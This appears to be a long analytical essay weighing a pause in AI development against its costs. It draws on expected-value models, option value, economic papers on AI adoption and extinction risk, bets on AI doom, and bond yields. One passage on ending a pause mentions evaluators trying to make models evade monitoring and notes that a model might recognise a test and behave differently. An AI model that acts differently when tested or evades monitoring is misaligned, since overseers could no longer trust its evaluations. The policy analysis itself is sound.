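The opposing case is that early rules do lasting damage. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it. The Catholic Church, for example, first called printing a "divine art" but later feared it. Dickinson argues that large companies shape such laws to suit themselves, while agencies are slow to update them. The article cites a Mississippi law that made social networks check users' ages, after which the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state and Mastodon said it could not afford to comply. Dickinson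 prefers general laws about fraud, injury and contracts, which courts can apply to new technologies as cases arise.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, has argued for an "innovation principle" instead of a precautionary one. It holds that most new technologies do more good than harm and that their risks are seldom irreversible, so governments should allow them by default and deal with problems as they appear.

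Relying on general laws after harm occurs is sensible for a faked advert or a cloned voice, since a court can punish the culprit and people can learn from the case. It fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to learn. For epistemic degradation, the approach is only partly convincing. Governments could correct some damage as they found it, but they would need to measure it, and general laws would not require anyone to do so. Reporting rules could also burden small companies, as Mississippi's law did, unless they applied only to the few companies that train frontier models.

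It would be fair for both sides to bear some of the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal in which people who want to restrict an activity provide some evidence of serious harm, and those who want to pursue it provide information about its safety. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to look for problems. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong form of the principle partly because it makes firms research the safety of their products.

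The standard of proof can't be certainty, however. A developer can show how often a chatbot makes false claims about elections, but can't prove that the chatbot will never damage a society's ability to find out what is true.

### How precaution could end

Scott Aaronson asked the people who signed the 2023 letter how anyone would know when to resume. Toxicologists have a useful model. When they know only what dose of a chemical is acceptable for animals, they usually divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. The factor of 100 is a temporary margin for ignorance that better evidence can replace. A pause could work the same way if the law specified what evidence would end it, who would judge that evidence, and what would happen if the results were unclear.

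For misinformation, a regulator could delay a new chatbot's general release while 200,000 volunteers, split evenly by lottery, used either that chatbot or the previous one for six months. The company could then release it unless the share of people who believed certain false claims was at least one percentage point higher in the group with the new chatbot. With 100,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than half a point on any one claim. The trial would miss harm to people who never used the chatbot, such as those deceived by propaganda made with it, so the regulator would need to study them separately.

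This trial can only be run on a model that exists, so a pause on training would block some of the evidence needed to end the pause, whereas a delay before release would not. This is a strong reason to aim precautions against misinformation at release. The danger of extinction might come from a model that a company was only using internally, so a regulator would need to intervene before release. The regulator might let training resume once independent evaluators had tried for a set time to make the strongest existing models evade monitoring and had failed. That would be weaker evidence than the misinformation trial could provide, because a model might recognise the test and behave differently afterwards.

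If the law also sets an end date, the burden of proof can shift on that date. Until then, developers would have to provide evidence of safety. After that, anyone who wanted an extension would have to provide new evidence of danger.

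## Expected value and the value of waiting

A government that followed maximin would compare policies only by their worst outcomes. Expected value counts every possible outcome, multiplying the value of each by its probability and adding the results. A government can use it to weigh an unproven harm against benefits that people already enjoy. If the harm is large enough, it can outweigh a certain benefit even when it is unlikely. For example, a sure gain of 10 is not worth a 5% chance of losing 1,000, because that chance has an expected loss of 50. So even if GPT-4 definitely made people more productive and was only maybe a risk to humanity, as one of Aaronson's readers argued in 2023, the risk could still outweigh the benefit.

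### When a pause breaks even

Judged by expected value, a pause is worth its cost if

rH + dL > B

- **H** is the harm that misinformation would do over the period of the pause.
- **r** is the share of that harm the pause averts.
- **L** is the cost of a catastrophe, such as human extinction.
- **d** is the amount by which the pause cuts the probability of that catastrophe.
- **B** is the value of the benefits people lose because of the pause.

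Suppose that B is 100, H is 40 and r is 0.1. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The pause would then prevent 0.1 × 40 = 4 in harm from misinformation, against a loss of 100. H would have to exceed 1,000 to justify the pause on these grounds alone. With H at 40, even a pause that prevented all misinformation would avert less harm than the loss of 100.

Now suppose that the pause also cuts the probability of a catastrophe by 0.002, and that the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100,000. The cut then prevents an expected loss of 200, twice the loss from the pause, which is enough on its own to justify pausing. The table varies r and d and keeps the other numbers the same.

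| r | d | Misinformation averted (rH) | Catastrophe averted (dL) | Total | Worth the cost of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 4 | 50 | 54 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 4 | 100 | 104 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 4 | 200 | 204 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 20 | 200 | 220 | Yes |
| 0.1 | −0.001 | 4 | −100 | −96 | No |

When r is 0.1, misinformation changes the answer only if d is between 0.00096 and 0.001, where the benefit of averting catastrophe almost equals the loss from the pause. In the last row, the pause gives the lead to a less careful country and so makes a catastrophe more likely.

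Someone who worries about epistemic degradation could treat it as the catastrophe. If the harm from a lasting loss of public knowledge is set at 5,000, the pause would have to cut the probability of that loss by almost two percentage points to be worthwhile. Nobody has evidence that a pause would do this, but it hasn't been ruled out.

Economists have a standard way to put a price on deaths, which Charles Jones uses in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. By the same calculation, a pause that cut the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $20,000 to each American. Jones adds that during the Covid pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to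 reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But it is hard to know whether a pause would reduce the risk of extinction at all.

The value of waiting depends on what companies do while they wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Some of the danger comes from each step to a stronger model, and a pause prevents it for a time. The rest comes from running existing models and continues during the pause. If the company used the pause to sell more computing power to customers, it would be no better at controlling the next model afterward.

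In Gan's main scenario, the company instead puts all its computing power into safety research before developing stronger models at the original pace. The probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If those figures were right, d would be about 0.67 and the case for delay would be overwhelming. But the figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which favours slowing down, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

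### Waiting for information

A pause might also be worthwhile because people would know more by the end of it. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed the idea in economics in 1974. They showed that people who compare only average outcomes will be too quick to do things they cannot undo. For example, a government that delays flooding a valley for a reservoir can still flood it next year, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it.

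Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new technology has a 30% chance of doing severe harm, for a loss of 300, and a 70% chance of being harmless, for a gain of 200. Waiting a year reduces the eventual gain or loss by a tenth, because people have the technology for less time.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead, with no way to stop the harm | 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 300 | 50 |
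| Wait a year and learn the truth | 0.7 × 180 | 126 |
| Go ahead, and stop any harm after a year at a loss of 30 | 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 30 | 131 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0.7 × 180 − 0.3 × 270 | 45 |

Going ahead now is worth 50, compared with zero for never going ahead. Waiting is worth 126, because a government that learns the technology is harmful can abandon it and lose nothing. The information doesn't have to be very good for waiting to be the better choice. If a year's wait had only a 10% chance of exposing a severe harm, it would still be worth about 53.

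If people can undo the harm, going ahead is better than waiting as long as stopping the harm costs less than about 47. Waiting is also worse if people learn nothing from it, which could easily happen if the harm shows up only when people use the technology.

In that case a small trial may be best. Suppose that a tenth of the public uses the technology for a year, and that this is enough to show whether it is harmful. If it is harmless, the trial users gain 2 in the first year and everyone gains 180 afterwards. If it is harmful, the loss is 30, even if nobody can undo the harm. The expected value of the trial is about 118, far more than that of releasing the technology to everyone or waiting and learning nothing. A trial would miss harms that appear only when almost everybody uses the technology, such as a general loss of trust in recordings.

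If a company offers a chatbot through its own website and the chatbot turns out to mislead voters, the company can change or withdraw it the same day, but it can't do that with weights it has published. Option value therefore supports more caution about publishing weights than about offering a chatbot through a website. It gives little support to a halt in training if the evidence about misinformation would come only from people using the models.

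### Learning over time and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the best-known economic case for going slowly. They imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and industries that have already adopted it may be unable to go back. A disaster seems less likely with each year that passes without one. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage.

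Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media platform, which might profit from AI-generated disinformation even if it was disastrous for democracy. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too soon, and the industries that could do the most harm may even be the first to adopt it.

In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using it would be unable to stop. It is best to take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the potential damage grows with its abilities. Delay also gives up relatively little when so much of the benefit lies far in the future.

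On these assumptions, people would learn almost nothing from a short pause. After six months without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls from 20% to 19.6%, and it takes 20 years to fall to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman also study when industries use a technology rather than when laboratories develop it. One policy they recommend is to keep AI out of the most dangerous industries for a time and let the others decide for themselves whether to use it. This is closer to restricting particular uses than to pausing training.

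They assume that people learn about the danger over time, no matter how few use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that a regulator discovers harm only through use, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. For example, suppose that AI brings benefits of 1 a year, does damage of 3 a year if it is harmful, and has a 45% chance of being harmful. Using it for the first year has an expected value of 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.35. But by the end of that year the regulator knows whether AI is harmful and can drop it if so. If the second year counts for 90% as much as the first, the chance to continue is worth 0.9 × 0.55 × 1, or about 0.5. This is more than the expected first-year loss, so the regulator should allow AI.

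This works only if people can stop using AI when they discover harm. If they can't, Gans finds that an optimistic regulator should hold back somewhat, while a pessimistic one may still want some early use in order to learn.

Gans's assumption fits misinformation better in one important way, because laboratory tests can easily miss what happens when millions of people react to a chatbot and to one another. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but has wider effects on behaviour once in use.

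Using a technology does not guarantee that people will learn about its effects. People burned leaded petrol for half a century and learned very little about its effects until somebody took the right measurements. A regulator who allows a technology in order to learn about it also has to fund the measurements.

Gans also treats the 2023 letter as a call to pause the adoption of AI, not the training of stronger models. If training had halted, researchers could still have learned from the use of GPT-4, and would have missed only what they could have learned from the use of the next model.

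Preparing for a harm can reduce the need to learn about it in advance. Gans suggests building a digital library of historical records now, with timestamps that nobody could alter. Someone who forged a letter in 2040 and dated it 2020 would have trouble explaining why the library had no record of it. The library would be useful whether or not governments paused AI, and it would cost far less than a pause.

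*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning from both use and the passage of time. In its model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator but gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company can expand the technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap when the evidence is reassuring and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A pause holds the cap at its current level for a while. The proof covers only the form of the rule, so a regulator would still need evidence to decide how much expansion to allow. The proof also assumes that nobody can scale the technology back, which is true of published model weights but not of most chatbots.

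### Growth, death and the timing of superintelligence

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) sets learning aside and considers a single gamble, in which AI makes the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how much people value becoming very rich. According to slides by Jones (2025), a 33% risk of extinction is acceptable if each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If each doubling adds at most half as much as the one before, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or lower. Jones remarks that people who are already comfortable don't need a fourth flat-screen television and would rather have more years to enjoy what they own.

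AI might provide those years as well. If it halved death rates, even the more cautious people in Jones's model would accept a risk of about 25%, since it makes little difference to them whether they die of cancer or because of AI. The acceptable risk changes so much with assumptions about medicine and human psychology that it would be unwise to base a law on any one of these figures.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42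 years.

Someone who expects the operation to become safer should sometimes wait. Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay, which balances the falling risk of extinction against the number of people who die of ordinary causes in the meantime. For an initial extinction risk of 20%, it gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk of extinction | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
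| 50% | 2 years 7 months |
| 90% | 1 year 3 months |

Waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after a company has built a system capable of superintelligence and before it puts the system to full use, because researchers could then study the actual system. He would therefore move quickly until that point and pause there for months or perhaps a few years. A pause called too early could also make people less willing to accept another one when it mattered.

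Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later, and anyone who gives those lives much weight should accept far less risk. The table also depends on a large assumption, that superintelligence would cure ageing soon after it arrives. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

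The argument about lifespan mostly counts against a pause aimed at misinformation. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If a six-month pause delayed a cure for ageing by six months, up to 31 million people might die who would otherwise have lived much longer, and B would be enormous. Few people think misinformation does that much harm in six months. Bostrom does mention damage to people's shared ability to know things as a danger from systems slightly weaker than superintelligence. In his models, that danger is a reason to keep the pause short, because people would be living with those systems until the pause ended.

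### Tiny probabilities and unreliable estimates

Expected value can give absurd results when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes have no limit. Suppose an unarmed man asks a passer-by for £10 and promises to use magic to repay her tomorrow. She thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. He then only has to promise her something worth more than £10 trillion, and by expected value she should hand over the money. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God.

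The break-even rule has the same weakness. A campaigner could claim a one-in-a-trillion chance that a forged video will set off events costing a quadrillion units. The expected loss is 1,000 units, so a pause that removed the danger would be worth ten times its cost. But an opponent could reply that the pause has the same chance of delaying a chatbot that would have exposed the forgery. Nobody has any evidence about which chance is larger, so the result depends only on how large a disaster each side imagines.

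Many researchers put the probability of extinction from AI at 1%, 10% or more. These probabilities are too high to dismiss all concern about extinction as Pascal's mugging, since people routinely act on 1% risks, for example when they buy insurance. But the case for a pause depends on how much it would change the probability. Someone could put the risk at 10% and still think that a six-month pause would reduce it by only one part in a million.

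Counting only people who are alive now is a useful check. With eight billion people, a cut of one in 500 saves 16 million lives on average and a cut of one in a million saves 8,000, so both are worth a lot. A cut of one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of a life, so it can look important only if L includes vast numbers of people who may never exist. A government should be very reluctant to halt an industry on that basis.

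Even moderate probabilities can mislead when they come from rough guesses. Suppose a government compares ten policies, all of them worthless, and its estimates are typically wrong by about 100 in either direction. The policy that looks best will seem worth about 150. The government will choose it and be disappointed, because the highest estimate is usually an overestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

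The remedy is to trust rough estimates less. Suppose policies of this kind are usually worth between −50 and 50. An analyst estimates that a pause is worth 200, with a typical error of 100, and that a law against cloned voices is worth 60, with a typical error of 20. After the standard statistical correction, the pause is worth about 40 and the law about 52. The law is now the better choice, although the original estimate for the pause was more than three times as high.

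This correction favours measures whose effects people can already observe, and it weakens the case for pausing AI development because of misinformation. It is less convincing for extinction, because the record of ordinary policies is weak evidence about policies that might prevent it. The correction also applies to forecasts of AI's benefits. If a company picks the most exciting of ten forecasts about curing disease, that forecast is probably too optimistic.

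### Who may accept the risk

Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) describes his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. Deciding whether to go ahead requires comparing the risk one would accept with an estimate of the actual risk.

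Aaronson estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He has since become much more worried, but he could now think the risk is higher and still be willing to accept the same level of risk as before.

*Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, an online post, points out that Jones was in effect calculating a Faust parameter. The answers range from 2% or less for Jones's cautious people to 97% in Bostrom's simplest model. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) found that humanity as a whole might reasonably accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept more. A selfish person will die within decades anyway and doesn't count what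 everyone else would lose. This is a good reason not to leave the choice to a few executives, even if they are honest and would die along with everyone else.

An official limit would have to specify a period as well as a number. Gan describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project to limit each company to, for example, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit for 18 months would have about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. If four companies did so and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be slightly more than half.

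Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A heart patient can ask about the risks and refuse the operation, but almost nobody has had that choice about superintelligence. Someone who accepts a 2% risk of their own death for the sake of knowledge is brave, though perhaps foolish. Imposing that risk on all eight billion people means an expected 160 million deaths, nearly all of them among people who never agreed to it.

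People's interests also conflict. Bostrom points out that an 85-year-old man with cancer may have little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy ten-year-old girl could wait decades for a safer one. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor tend to have fewer good years ahead of them without it. But many of them have grandchildren whose lives they might not want to gamble with.

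A pause would impose risks without consent too. The man with cancer might die waiting for a cure, and he never agreed to that. A commenter on Aaronson's 2023 post, writing as someone less privileged than the signatories, thought AI could greatly benefit most people on Earth. The commenter said anyone who wanted to put future generations ahead of living people should first win a democratic vote, preferably a worldwide one.

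Nobody could get unanimous consent to develop superintelligence or to pause it, so requiring such consent would rule out both. Societies allow people to impose some risks on others. Airlines fly over houses without asking each resident, and most people think this is fair because the risk is tiny, the residents can fly too, and the airline has to pay if a plane crashes. A substantial risk of extinction is not tiny, and nobody could be compensated afterward. The case for asking the public before taking that risk is therefore much stronger than for an ordinary technology, and the closest available way to ask is through elected legislatures.

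Misinformation also harms people who never agreed to the risk, such as a voter who has never used a chatbot but believes a forged advert. That risk is much more like the ones legislatures already handle, because voters can demand stricter rules if the first ones fail. But they can only do that if they can tell the rules are failing, so their consent would mean less if AI had seriously damaged their ability to find out what is true.

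## What bets can and cannot settle

Anyone can claim that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, or that the danger is imaginary, and lose nothing if they are wrong. The economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan have therefore challenged people who predict an AI catastrophe to bet money on it. They assume that a bet reveals what someone really believes, an idea philosophers have taken seriously for a century. It works much better for predictions about misinformation than for predictions about extinction.

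### Prices as a measure of belief

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring it by the odds at which the person would bet, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti soon developed the same idea independently. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. If a woman would buy the ticket for anything under 30p and sell it for anything over 30p, her credence in rain is 30%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, de Finetti identified credences with these betting prices.

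Bets can also expose inconsistent beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is 51% sure that a claim is true and 51% sure that it is false. She would pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. She has spent $1.02 on tickets that will pay $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Avoiding one requires only consistency, though, so someone who is 99% sure that the Moon is made of cheese and 1% sure that it isn't would avoid it despite being wrong about the Moon.

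Ramsey thought the method was sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because some people enjoy gambling while others hate it. Extinction poses a far worse problem, because nobody would be left to pay or spend the winnings from a ticket that pays £1 million if everyone dies. That ticket is worthless both to someone who is 90% sure of extinction and to someone who thinks it is impossible.

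The stock market doesn't offer a much better way to bet on an AI catastrophe. An investor who expected AI to kill everyone in 2032 could bet that AI companies' shares would fall, but she might go bankrupt first if the shares tripled by 2031. She could buy the shares instead and perhaps get rich, but that is a bet that AI will be powerful, which people who expect powerful AI to be safe can also make.

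### Paying the pessimist first

*Betting on bad futures* describes a workaround that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The optimist pays at the start, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum later if the world is still there.

Caplan made a bet like this with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017, and gives the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface then, or if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. Yudkowsky, who wrote the terms, asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's unbroken record of winning public bets.

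Nobody else took up the offer until 2026, when Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, accepted $250 on the same terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) calls this a much better deal for himself, since he expects to double his money in less than four years. Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024 with a donor to animal charities, who gave €10,000 to PauseAI. Colbourn must pay back twice that, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

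| Bet | Paid first | Owed if the world survives, before inflation | Due | Optimist's yearly return above inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Colbourn and the donor, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | About 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | January 2030 | About 19% or more |

These bets are, in effect, loans. Caplan regards the first one mainly as a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates will stay below 5.5% a year. If they rose above that, he could double his money by 2030 without betting.

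### A loan of $1,000

Suppose a sceptic pays a believer $1,000 now, and she will repay him in five years if the world survives. If he can earn 5% a year elsewhere, he needs a repayment of at least $1,276, which is what his $1,000 would otherwise grow to. This minimum is the same whatever he thinks the chance of doom is, because his other investment would also be worthless if the world ended. If he puts that chance at 1% and divides $1,276 by his 99% chance of surviving to collect, he gets about $1,289, which is slightly too high.

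The believer can borrow $1,000 from a bank at 10% a year. After five years she would owe about $1,611 (1,000 × 1.1⁵). If the world ended, she would not have to repay the bank either. So she should not promise the sceptic more than that, even if she is 90% sure of doom.

Any repayment between $1,289 and $1,611 suits them both. Settling on $1,450 wouldn't prove that they disagree about the end of the world, because two people who both thought doom was impossible could make the same deal if one could earn only 5% and the other would have to pay a bank 10%. The range shows that a bet can benefit both sides, but we can't infer from it how far apart their credences are, because a believer who puts doom at 10% has the same upper limit as one who puts it at 90%.

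The sceptic's trust in the believer matters much more than his view of AI. If he sees a 21% chance that she will break her promise even if the world survives, he needs her to promise $1,276 ÷ 0.79, or about $1,615. That is more than she should offer, so they can't agree on a bet.

Many other things can affect a bet's price. The terms of Colbourn's 2024 bet reflect how much he valued publicity and an early donation, as well as how frightened he was. Banks would not lend to him because his income was small and irregular, but he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, which critics pointed out was much cheaper than the bet. Colbourn replied that he couldn't count on that rate lasting, that he wanted people to see he was serious, and that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than double the amount in 2028.

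Caplan also says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This might be fair to someone who was certain of doom and cared only about her own pleasure. But someone who puts doom at 60% has a 40% chance of surviving and having to repay her debts, and she may prefer to spend her money trying to improve those odds. Most people who feared nuclear war in the 1960s kept paying into their pensions, and few would say they were only pretending to be afraid.

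When one of these bets is settled, people will learn less from it than they might expect. The only result anyone can see is the sceptic winning. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2030 a 20% chance, another gives it 1%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives to 2030, the observer should favour the second forecaster by only about 55% to 45%, because the first also gave survival an 80% chance.

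### What interest rates reveal

Anyone who lends money for 30 years is counting on people still being around to repay it, so the bond market is a much larger version of Caplan's bet. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that investors would save less if they expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. In the first case they would have plenty of money later, and in the second they would have no use for savings. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest rates.

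The simplest version of the argument uses a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule, after the same Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + g/σ

- **r** is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.
- **ρ** is the rate at which people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it.
- **g** is the growth rate of consumption.
- **σ** measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another.

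If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. A risk of extinction would also raise the rate, but through ρ. In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

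Rates have risen since then. In August, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was around 3%, near an 18-year high. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price.) In September, *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that the increase in 10-year rates since February was mostly in real rates, not expected inflation.

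But the increase doesn't show that investors now expect AI to transform or end the world. Robertson's sources blame heavy borrowing by governments and by AI companies, which had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in the year so far, double the total for all of 2025. Analysts at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in November, and Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as evidence that government deficits were the real cause. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, describes how competition for wealth could also raise rates well before any breakthrough, if households came to believe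 that one was on the way.

Studies of AI news have found the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined how US bond yields moved after 30 releases of major models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Investors may have come to expect slower growth in consumption, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. But AI might also be enriching people who save a lot, or making government debt look safer, and Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

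In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate, roughly the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the few days around AI releases, their estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. They call the overall rise a puzzle.

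The theory has exceptions too. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that growth might not raise rates if AI brought new goods that people badly wanted. For example, someone who expected to be able to buy an extra century of life in 2045 would have good reason to save. Uncertainty about growth can also lower rates, because people save more when they fear becoming poor. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates.

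Even if the theory were exactly right, interest rates would be a poor guide to whether to pause. With the same values for σ and ordinary impatience, a real rate of 3% could mean that investors expect 2% growth and no danger, or 1% growth and a 1% chance of extinction every year. Moderate fears would also be hard to detect. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would add only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly rate on a 30-year bond, much less than the recent rise that economists are struggling to explain. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points, so today's rates are some evidence that most investors don't expect extinction.

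We can learn almost nothing about misinformation from interest rates. If a slow loss of public knowledge reduced growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, real rates would fall by about the same amount, and nobody could identify the cause.

### A bet on trust in news

People who disagree about misinformation should be able to bet in the ordinary way, because they don't have to worry about whether the winner will be alive to collect. Refusing to bet at any odds would therefore be more suspicious than it is for extinction. Their difficulty is wording a bet that captures what they disagree about.

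The Reuters Institute put average trust in news at 37% across 48 countries and territories in 2026. Suppose Ben wants AI development paused because of misinformation, and Ann thinks he is exaggerating. Ann might agree to pay Ben £1,000 if the Reuters Institute's 2030 report puts average trust at 33% or lower, and Ben might agree to pay Ann £1,000 otherwise.

Ben could win for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, several governments might take over their public broadcasters, and trust might fall to 32%. Adding "because of AI" to the bet would not help much, since a referee would then have to know what trust would have been without AI, which is what Ann and Ben are arguing about. They could instead bet that trust will fall further in countries where many people get news from chatbots, but those countries differ from the rest in other ways. Even if AI caused the whole fall, the models responsible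 might be ones that people were already using in 2026, and a pause on training would leave those in place.

The figure could also change without anyone changing their mind. If the institute added six countries where trust averaged 20%, and nothing else changed, the average would fall from 37% to about 35%. Ann and Ben could prevent this by counting only the original 48. They would find it harder to agree on what the number means. Part of a fall in trust might be healthy, and a population that believed convincing propaganda would report high trust.

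Timing could spoil the bet too. Trust might fall to 30% in 2028 and recover by 2030, or hold steady until 2030 and then collapse. Ben would lose in both cases, even if he was right about the danger. The institute might also stop publishing the survey.

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky suspects AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, while Caplan expects something more like electricity or the internet. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if at least one of several conditions plausibly holds in any year up to the end of 2044. One of them concerns a very large increase in the world's real output, measured "conceptually, as opposed to officially". The bet handles such vague measures in an unusual way, by letting Caplan, who would have to pay, judge what is plausible.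 That works between people who trust each other, but campaigners and AI companies would be unlikely to agree to it.

Ann and Ben would probably learn more from several narrow bets than from one broad one. They could pay for a yearly test in which a random sample of people watch ten recordings, some of them genuine, and say which are fake. Ann and Ben could bet on how many of the genuine recordings people would reject. This would measure the damage Ben fears, but they would still disagree about the cause.

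### Five forecasts for 2030

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that people would adapt to propaganda bots, and in 2023 he published five forecasts to accompany that argument. He staked some of his reputation on them, but no money.

| Forecast for 2030 | His credence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of his readers will say that a good friend of over a month turned out to be a chatbot, or that they strongly suspect it | 95% |
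| His readers' median estimate of the share of people they follow on Twitter who are secretly chatbots will be 5% or less | 85% |
| The same estimate will be 1% or less | 60% |
| AI will not be able to write posts as good as his better ones (those at the 75th percentile) | 45% |
| Humans will write most of the top ten politics blogs on Substack | 90% |

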